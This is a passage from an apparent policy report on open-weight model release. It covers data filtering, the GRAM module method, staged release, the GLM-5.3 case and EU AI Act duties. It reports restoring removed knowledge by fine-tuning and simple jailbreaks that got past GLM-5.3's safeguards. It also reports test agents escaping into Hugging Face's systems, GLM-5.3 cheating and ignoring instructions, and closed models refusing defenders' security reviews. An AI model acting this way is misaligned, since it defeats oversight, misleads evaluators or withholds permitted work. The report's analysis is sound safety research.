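O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on related scientific papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models protected by the best post-training methods could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the competing methods. This matters because ordinary users could otherwise restore a dangerous ability by accident.

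Ten thousand steps is still not much training. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect finding suitable text to be the greater obstacle, since the benchmark and papers they used cost their makers over $200,000 to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues agree that the computing cost is trivial for an attacker who already has the text. The protection therefore depends heavily on how scarce the removed material is.

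Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains the resistance. They argue that the absence of that information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the information. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text when both were used together.

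O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document can usually read it without the model, so the model offers limited extra help. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long technical task, where a strong model could explain and combine dozens of papers that its user does not understand. Tse and colleagues similarly consider unlearning insufficient in models that learn well from their prompts, so this weakness becomes more serious as models improve.

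The models in the study were also weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests measured knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an experiment.

### What filtering can and cannot target

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two other groups found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while insulting someone or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

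Filtering training data can have a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026) found this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient on the unwanted subject.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company reused an earlier model's filters for material on weapons of mass destruction and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After both models had been trained to stop refusing, they scored about the same on biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

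The most likely reason is that halving a dataset leaves the model with plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal, but add that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult. A developer's statement that it "filtered hazardous data" is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Outsiders need to know what kinds of material the filter removed, how much of the relevant material it missed, and how the finished model compares with an unfiltered one.

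### Evo 2 and other models of biology

In Evo 2, a model of DNA, filtering the training data only partly separated harmful knowledge from the rest of the model. Its release was unusually open, and its developers shared the weights, code and training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says they trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. They excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, leaving out viruses that infect human cells weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. But researchers at Scale and several partner institutions found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model despite the filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

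The Evo 2 developers did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the exact effect of the exclusion is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with a different family of models, training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

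Filtering the training data worked badly as a lasting barrier. Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance with little compute, although larger models needed more. Specialised biology models are small compared with language models, and most of the relevant data is public, so neither model size nor access to data is likely to slow an attacker much. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the most sensitive data, as well as filtering. Their results give some reason to think that data controls would help, because the models mostly had to be trained on a family of viruses to perform well on it and gained little from training on related families.

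### GRAM: confining an ability to a removable part

Filtering has another disadvantage, which is that nobody gets the removed ability, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants one version for the public and another for vetted laboratories has to train two models. In July 2026 the research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, presented a way to get both from a single training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works as follows:

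1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and a separate set for each dual-use subject, meaning a subject with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology.
2. For each of these subjects, the developer adds a small module, a group of extra artificial neurons, to every layer of the model.
3. When the model processes general text, training updates the general weights. Occasionally it also switches on a random module, so that general performance does not come to depend on which modules are present.
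4. When the model processes virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, about half in the main experiment.
5. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and much of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

The researchers scored each model by how well it predicted text, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it predicts only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

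The first experiment used 2 million children's stories and a tiny model. In one example, deleting the module for a topic reduced the score on that topic to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on it. Neither score is close to zero, because stories about different topics share most of their language. On average, topics whose modules stayed in place scored 0.95.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four dual-use domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They compared GRAM with three alternatives: filtering, adapters trained on top of a filtered model, and the unlearning method MaxEnt. They wanted five versions of the model, one with none of the four domains and four with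 a single domain each. In the last column of the table, a lower score means more complete removal.

| Method | Training needed for five versions | After a little further training on the removed domain | Score on removed domains when half the data has no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Five full runs | Removal largely holds | 0.85 |
| GRAM | One run | About the same as filtering | 0.60 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | Equivalent of one run | About the same as filtering | 0.85 |
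| Unlearning | Equivalent of one run | Most of the ability returns | Not reported |

The last column may be the most important for real training data, which nobody can label perfectly. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it. With GRAM, all the modules are active while the model processes unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb most of what that text teaches about virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier, related method that also tolerated labelling errors when used to remove biology learned from Wikipedia, though it made training less efficient.

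With all four GRAM modules switched on, the model did as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone, whereas combining several adapters made performance worse. Switching each of the four modules on or off can therefore provide 16 versions of a model.

This flexibility is more useful to a company with many kinds of customer than to one planning a single open release. If a developer needs only a public version without virology, one filtered training run is enough. GRAM becomes attractive when the developer also wants to offer the complete model to approved users. The developer could then publish the weights without the module and run the full version as a service. Adapters allow the same arrangement and are already familiar, although Roland and colleagues suspect that adapters would perform worse with larger amounts of specialised data.

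In either case, the developer has to protect the withheld part as carefully as it would protect a dangerous model. When Roland and colleagues switched a module back on, the ability returned to about its full level. Anyone who stole the withheld part could presumably do the same by adding it to the public weights.

### How far the GRAM results go

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and removal was more effective in larger models. However, the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the virology it was supposed to keep did not fit the trend.

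The improvement with size is measured against an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer that judges releases against an absolute limit therefore can't assume that a very large model is safe just because its virology module is gone.

The tests of tamper resistance were also mild. The researchers tried to restore each removed ability with about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They say this represents a limited attacker, and they expect partial recovery with more data or computing power.

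Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models, and that the company has not used it in Claude and may never do so. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which only indirectly shows whether they could help with a real task. The researchers also don't know how training a GRAM model to follow instructions affects it. This is a serious gap for open releases, because most developers publish the assistant version, and post-training might spread the confined knowledge back into the general weights.

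Like filtering, GRAM does not stop users from supplying the missing knowledge themselves. Roland and colleagues answer that the developer of a closed model could still monitor prompts for large amounts of virology, and that having to supply the material at least makes an attacker's task harder. Only the second argument applies to open-weight models.

### Why software security is harder to remove

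Virology is a favourable case for all these methods because much of the relevant knowledge is in recognisable scientific papers. The ability to find software flaws is harder to separate because a model learns much of it from ordinary code, bug reports and manuals. A model trained without any of this material could hardly program, while removing only texts about attacks would probably leave most of its ability to find flaws intact.

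GRAM had a cybersecurity module, but it was trained on research papers. The researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. Lisp was a closer test of programming skill, and GRAM confined it successfully. But Lisp is easy to label because it looks different from other languages. A lesson about memory errors is harder to label because it looks the same whether the reader intends to fix them or exploit them.

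Even a model's skills in different programming languages can be difficult to separate. Proud and Fram edited all of a model's layers to remove Perl and tried to stop at the right moment, but three of five runs damaged its skill in Bash, another language, before they had removed enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the material that the method was supposed to protect, and all five new runs still damaged Bash first. The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable, but neither suggests that developers could remove something less distinct than a language, such as the ability to write attacks.

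The experiments with tailored agent software also support this view, because open models became much better at repairing security flaws despite being taught hardly anything about security. If so much of the skill comes from ordinary persistence and careful editing, filtering security texts out of the training data will not remove it.

Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit closely intertwined abilities such as offensive hacking and defensive security. Siddiqui and colleagues add that models can infer harmful information from harmless data, which stronger models will probably do more often. Leaving out training environments that reward successful attacks may make a model less skilled at attacking, but developers should not claim that the model lacks the ability.

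### Judging components alone or together

A developer can judge a component by itself if combining it with the rest of the release, or with what is already public, would not let outsiders make anything much more dangerous. Guard models and benchmark scores usually meet this condition, as does a fine-tune that anyone could make from public weights and data.

Weights almost never meet the condition. In Brey's three-level framework, the weights are one artifact, but an assessment of them has to cover the other artifacts and applications that people can derive from them. For a language model, these include versions that no longer refuse requests, specialized versions trained on public data, and other models trained on its outputs. The assessment also has to cover any private text the weights can reproduce and what the model can do with documents in its prompt. A developer assessing a training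 recipe has to consider other companies' models as well as its own.

Some components are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. A model trained without certain texts may be acceptable to publish, and a collection of those texts may add little for people who could find them anyway. Together they give an attacker a capable model and the material to restore the missing knowledge. The same is true of a GRAM model and its deleted module. The developer should decide on both components together, even if it plans to publish them a year apart.

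Data that others release later can also undermine a filter. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained without certain data because that data is scarce, a university might later put a well-organised collection of it online. The developer's original judgement would no longer hold, but it could not withdraw the weights. Before relying on a filter, a developer should therefore consider how long the data is likely to stay scarce. Most published biology data is unlikely to stay scarce for long, while a company's private laboratory records might stay out of reach for years.

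A claim that a dangerous ability is missing needs the same worst-case testing as any other claim about open weights. The testers should have everything in the planned release and everything relevant that is already public. They should try to restore the ability in the exact file the developer intends to publish, using further training, documents in the prompt, and both together. If the ability stays weak despite the efforts of the strongest attacker the developer is worried about, the removal has reduced the risk. If the ability comes back, the developer should decide about the release as if it had never been removed.

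## When should each part be released, and to whom first?

Even a thorough worst-case test leaves doubts about what people will do with a model. A developer with such doubts can publish the weights anyway, or hold them back for a few months, give some people limited access and see what they find. Honest users have to do without the weights in the meantime, but the developer can still decide later whether to publish them.

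### The value of waiting

A hypothetical example shows how much keeping the choice open can be worth. Suppose open weights would yield 10 units of benefit a month for 24 months, after which the model is obsolete. There is a 10% chance that the model proves harmful, in which case publishing it causes a loss of L units. The expected value of publishing now is therefore 240 − 0.1L units.

The developer could instead offer restricted access for a two-month trial. This yields half the usual monthly benefit, or 10 units in total, and has an 80% chance of revealing harm if the model is harmful. If the trial reveals harm, the developer keeps the weights closed and gets no further benefit. Otherwise the developer publishes them and collects 10 units a month for the remaining 22 months.

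The chance of publishing after the trial is 92%, the sum of a 90% chance that the model is harmless and a 2% chance that it is harmful but the trial misses it. The expected benefit is 10 + 0.92 × 220, or 212.4 units, and the expected loss is 0.02L. Waiting reduces the expected benefit by 27.6 units and the expected loss by 0.08L, so it is the better choice when L exceeds 345, about one and a half times the most the release could yield.

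The result depends heavily on the share d of harmful cases that the trial reveals. Waiting is better when L exceeds 220 + 100/d.

| Harmful cases the trial reveals | Waiting beats publishing now if L exceeds | Chance of harm after a clean trial | Publishing after a clean trial is a mistake if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 345 | 2.2% | 10,120 |
| 50% | 420 | 5.3% | 4,180 |
| 10% | 1,220 | 9.1% | 2,420 |

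If a trial reveals only 10% of harmful cases, a clean result lowers the estimated chance of harm only from 10% to 9.1%. That doesn't justify publishing if the possible loss is very large. A trial that reveals nothing leaves the developer 10 units worse off.

The example assumes that a closed model has no value, but the developer could still run it as a service. If that yielded 5 units a month, waiting would be better once the loss reached 235. The example also assumes that the trial never misidentifies a harmless model as harmful. If 10% of harmless models were wrongly kept closed, the loss would have to exceed about 593 for waiting to be better.

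The trial is worth running because developers can't recall weights once they publish them. If recall were possible, they could publish at once, watch what happened and withdraw the harmful models, limiting the damage to what occurred before withdrawal.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the next two versions in May and August. In November it published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

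By the time OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, two researchers from Brown University had already published their own model of the same size. The delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions, but the lack of misuse was hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or people who wanted to abuse it may not have bothered with the small versions.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks in August

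Z.ai chose a much shorter delay for a much more capable model. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said that selected security partners would evaluate the model first and that it would release the weights in two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

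The model had the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, and cybersecurity skills grew "faster than we expected". The card gives these scores:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
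| ExploitGym, six hours | Working attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full attack on 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

These comparisons are less exact than they look. An Italian analysis, noze's *GLM-5.3*, points out that Z.ai adjusted the six hours on ExploitGym for each model's speed, so they are not clock time. Z.ai itself ran only three of the models on that test. Still, the improvement over GLM-5.2 is too large for these details to explain.

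GLM-5.3 became slightly better at finding flaws and more than twice as good at exploiting them. Defenders benefit from both skills, but they mainly need to find and repair flaws, so the larger improvement was in the skill that attackers need more. A developer that looked only at CyberGym would have seen a seven-point rise and had little reason for concern.

Z.ai had some reason to expect this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai intended the model to get better at finding flaws, but its skill at building attacks went beyond what the company had aimed for. Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had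 AI agents build some of them, and for some tasks the agents also designed the rewards. A developer that trains this way knows less about what it is rewarding, so it has reason to test for related skills as well as the intended one.

Z.ai also used the announcement to help defenders. It opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and offered to scan other projects' code. It also added safeguards against malicious requests, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights once they were public.

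Z.ai restricted access less than the phrase "selected security partners" suggests. It opened its API on 19 August, five days after the announcement, at the same price as GLM-5.2, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. It also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion parameters, while still withholding those of the full model. Z.ai announced the release of the full weights on 28 August, although noze found that they had been on Hugging Face since 25 August. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and Flash about 441,000 times.

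### What outsiders found afterwards

The most detailed independent findings came after the release. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September Anthropic published a more critical analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They wrote that the model could build complete attacks without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they granted that defenders could benefit too.

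Flash may be the more worrying model. Anthropic found that Flash could assemble a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). If so, Z.ai delayed the larger model while giving away a cheaper one that could already do serious damage.

A month later the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec wrote in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that it had reached some answers by cheating. Such behaviour also matters to defenders, who might let the model act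 freely on their own networks.

### The replies

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it had a commercial reason to criticise the release. Critics of closed developers had been making this argument since July. In *when guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, accused closed developers of stepping up their lobbying because open models had nearly caught up. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong, and it doesn't apply to CAISI, which does not sell models.

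A better reply is that safeguards on closed models also stop defenders. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. American closed models refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Ng's team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own open-source project, and both refused, Ng writes in *open models open harnesses open security*. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web company Vercel, had engineers test GLM-5.3 and expected its low price to make it a boon for defenders, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

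Others thought the fears were exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a July evaluation by the US and UK AI safety institutes, in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. This was somewhat reassuring about Kimi K3, but a month later GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark.

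These replies show that defenders gained from an open model with strong security skills, which Anthropic does not dispute, but they don't establish that Z.ai had to publish the weights in August. Hugging Face and Ng's team needed a model that would answer them, and a hosted GLM-5.3 with lighter restrictions for defenders could have done much of the same work while Z.ai withheld the weights for longer.

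### What two weeks could establish

Two weeks is enough to run the standard benchmarks, try known tricks for getting past refusals, and let partners scan their most important code. Anthropic used simple techniques, so Z.ai's partners could probably have found the same weaknesses in that time. But fixing them would mainly have improved the hosted service. CAISI (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

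This period is too short for most other purposes. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, and published its findings on GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after 28 August. Repairs take even longer. Z.ai's ledger listed an average of nine flaws per project, and many of these projects rely on volunteers. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A trial with trusted partners also could not show what criminals would do with the model.

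It is harder to tell whether the trial could have changed the decision. Z.ai named the release date at the start, which suggests that it expected the model to pass. A developer that wants a real test should write down beforehand which results would stop the release, because otherwise it can explain away almost any bad result.

One reasonable rule for GLM-5.3 would have been to hold back the weights if a version without refusals could cheaply build working attacks on current, widely used software and no public model could do the same. Anthropic's finding about Chrome suggests that even Flash would have failed this test. Another reasonable rule would have been to delay release if partners reported that serious flaws the model could find easily were still unrepaired in software that hospitals or utilities depend on. Under either rule, the developer could release the weights once the repairs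 were widely installed or a comparable model was public.

Longer delays can help considerably if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were widely available. That head start is getting shorter. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, but AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

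### Who gets access first

Thinking Machines describes a tension in staged release. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but each time access expands, more people who might misuse the models get it too. The company proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and moving quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. The developer can learn different things from each option.

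| Form of access | What the developer learns | Whom it excludes | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted partners | What experts can do with the model, including versions that do not refuse | Small projects and researchers without connections | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers train the model to do, and whether this weakens its refusals | People who cannot send their data away or who need to study the weights | Yes |
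| Gated download | Who asked for the weights and the purpose they gave | People who cannot or will not identify themselves | No, once someone has a copy |

Vetted access is the best way to learn about deliberate misuse. A skilled partner can try what a criminal would try while the developer records how much the model helps. Ordinary API use reveals less, because someone planning a serious attack can avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. Logs from such a service may therefore look reassuring for the same reason the weak trial in the example did.

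The drawback of giving defenders early access is that someone has to decide who counts as a defender. A bank's security team can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may have no employer to vouch for them. The model's developer should reserve places for these volunteers, since attackers will have access to their code too.

Hosted fine-tuning is better for discovering accidents. If harmless training data, such as a hospital's, weakens the model's refusals, the developer can detect this across many customers and publish a warning before anyone has the weights. The developer can also inspect the training data and reject a customer who is plainly teaching the model to write malware. However, it learns little about methods that its service does not offer, such as editing the weights directly.

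The developer learns the least from a gated download. The developer can require people to accept a policy, as with Apertus, or check their identity and plans, but cannot see what happens after the download. A gated download is useful when a partner needs to examine the weights themselves, for example to find out whether a removed ability is really gone. The developer should plan as if the weights will become public, because any recipient can publish them.

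### Objections to delay

An early version of staged access failed in roughly this way. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. A leak ends all the remaining stages at once, and it may leave honest users worse off than criminals, because honest users still follow the original terms. This is a strong argument against distributing weights widely as an intermediate step, but a much weaker one against hosted access, where a leak requires someone to break into the developer's systems.

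Delay also favours partners with early access, who can repair their products, learn to use the model and advertise the results while their smaller competitors wait. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Sacks was objecting to government restrictions, but a voluntary delay can have similar effects if the developer picks its own customers as partners. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 for most of its two-week delay, so it had a commercial reason to delay as well as a safety one. Favouritism would be harder with published criteria for choosing partners and a deadline by which the developer must release the weights or explain why not.

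The third complaint is that rivals will publish something similar anyway. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that a rival's release would cause the same harm. Waiting then prevents only half as much expected harm, so L has to exceed 690 instead of 345 to justify waiting. The true threshold would be somewhat lower, because users could switch to the rival's model and so lose less from the delay. Competition therefore weakens the case for waiting but doesn't remove it, particularly when the possible loss is very large.

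### An order for the components

A model well below the limit on risk doesn't need stages, and its developer can publish everything at once. For a model near the limit, the developer should generally release what it can withdraw before what it cannot, and what mostly helps defenders before what mostly helps attackers. That suggests the following order:

1. **Private warnings, then documentation and the guard model.** Maintainers should hear about flaws the model has found before the public does. Test results let outsiders plan their own evaluations, and a guard model gives deployers time to set up filters.
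2. **Hosted access for vetted evaluators and defenders.** Some of them should get a version without refusals, since that is the version everyone will have after publication.
3. **The public application, the API and hosted fine-tuning.** Most people get the benefits at this stage, and the developer can still correct mistakes.
4. **The assistant's weights, with compressed copies and general-purpose agent software.** The base model can come out at the same time, unless the developer removed a dangerous ability after pretraining. Each size needs its own tests, because Flash shows that a smaller model may be dangerous enough, and it costs less to run.
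5. **Training data and the general recipe.** Researchers lose less from a few months' delay than people who want to use the model, and the developer needs time to check the data for illegal and private material. A checkpoint from before a safety intervention should wait for separate tests.
6. **Specialist versions built from scarce data, agent software tailored for attacks, and training environments that reward attacks.** These should come last, and some should stay private.

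GLM-5.3 shows why the last group should not come out earlier. It had the same base model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and its extra skill came from Z.ai's post-training. Publishing the environments during the two-week delay would have given well-equipped teams a way to build a similar model while Z.ai was still testing GLM-5.3.

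## What do licences and laws require a developer to include or withhold?

A developer that releases a model in stages must also follow the law wherever people use the model and choose licence terms for each component. As of December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed rules on what developers must disclose. American export controls mainly affect weights that are still private. China encourages open releases but keeps the power to stop them.

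### What the European Union requires for each component

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Posting weights on a public site as part of a commercial activity counts as offering the model, even if the download is free. The developer, not the hosting site, is then the "provider" and must meet the Act's duties.

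Those duties are lighter for models under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Component or duty | Open-source model within the exemption | Any other general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and information on the architecture | The developer must publish them | No duty to publish |
| Instructions, capabilities and limitations | The developer must publish them | The developer must give them to companies that build on the model |
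| Technical documentation of training and testing | No duty | The developer must keep it and show it to the EU's AI Office on request |
| Summary of the training content | The developer must publish it | The developer must publish it |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| The training data and code themselves | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign companies | No duty | Required |

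The exemption therefore requires less than the Open Source AI Definition, which also requires the training code. But the exemption sets strict conditions on the licence. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. It may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. So an acceptable-use policy like the one on Muse Spark Open could fit the exemption, although it excludes the model from every class in the Model Openness Framework.

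A developer can keep the exemption while selling optional support or a premium version, but not if the model is available only on the developer's own website and the developer charges for access or shows advertisements there. The Commission also treats collecting personal data as a form of payment, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer that gates downloads can therefore ask for people's identities to prevent misuse, but it could lose the exemption if it also uses the answers to find customers.

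Developers who release a model under a free licence still have two duties, because the licence reveals little about the training data. They must have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, as the Apertus team does. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, for which the Commission provides a template. Xu and colleagues report that the first version of Apertus came with documentation based on the EU template.

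Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain their models. If they can no longer reconstruct what data they used, they can disclose and justify the gap.

### Why models with systemic risk lose the exemption

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 17 trillion tokens over two rounds, which took about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about 70% of the threshold. Fine-tuning also counts towards the total.

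One of the Commission's reasons for the exemption is that publishing the weights and instructions already provides some of the transparency that the waived duties are meant to secure. But publication does nothing to reduce the danger from a very capable model, so this reasoning does not extend to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

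These duties are hard to apply to open weights. The developer has to track serious incidents but cannot see what people do with their copies. The AI Office also counts theft of the weights as a serious incident, even though the developer may be planning to publish them a month later. Theft before release still matters because the thief gets the model before the developer has finished testing it or warned anyone about the flaws the model can find.

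The threshold may be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments. If it stays the same, the exemption will cover fewer and fewer of the open models that people most want to use.

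The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

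### When someone who changes a model becomes a provider

Most people who fine-tune a model take on none of these duties. Under the Commission's guideline, they become providers only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, they usually have to document only their own changes and new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, they take on the full duties for such models.

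A third is a lot of extra training. To make the smaller Apertus 1.5 model understand images and sound as well, the team trained its predecessor on about 4 trillion tokens, on top of the original 15 trillion. This added about 27% to the original training, not counting the fine-tuning that followed. An outsider who did the same work would probably still not be a provider. The question does not arise for the Apertus team, because a developer's own later versions count as the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

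The threshold drops sharply when the person changing a model does not know how much computing power the original took and cannot estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, it is then a third of 10²³ calculations. For the larger Apertus model, that would be about 70 times lower than the threshold based on its actual training compute. A developer can prevent this by publishing its training compute, which takes little effort.

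Computing power is a poor measure of danger, however. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power, so someone who does it will not normally become a provider. The Commission says it set the threshold because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large changes. This suggests that the developer of a model with systemic risk is expected to foresee the effects of small changes, including the removal of refusals. A worst-case fine-tuning test is an obvious way to do that.

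Finished applications come under separate rules. A company that builds an open-weight model into a product may be the provider of that product, while the model's developer remains responsible for the model. A developer that publishes both a model and a product has both sets of duties. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

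### Export controls and the voluntary framework in the United States

In 2024 the NTIA advised the American government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them yet.

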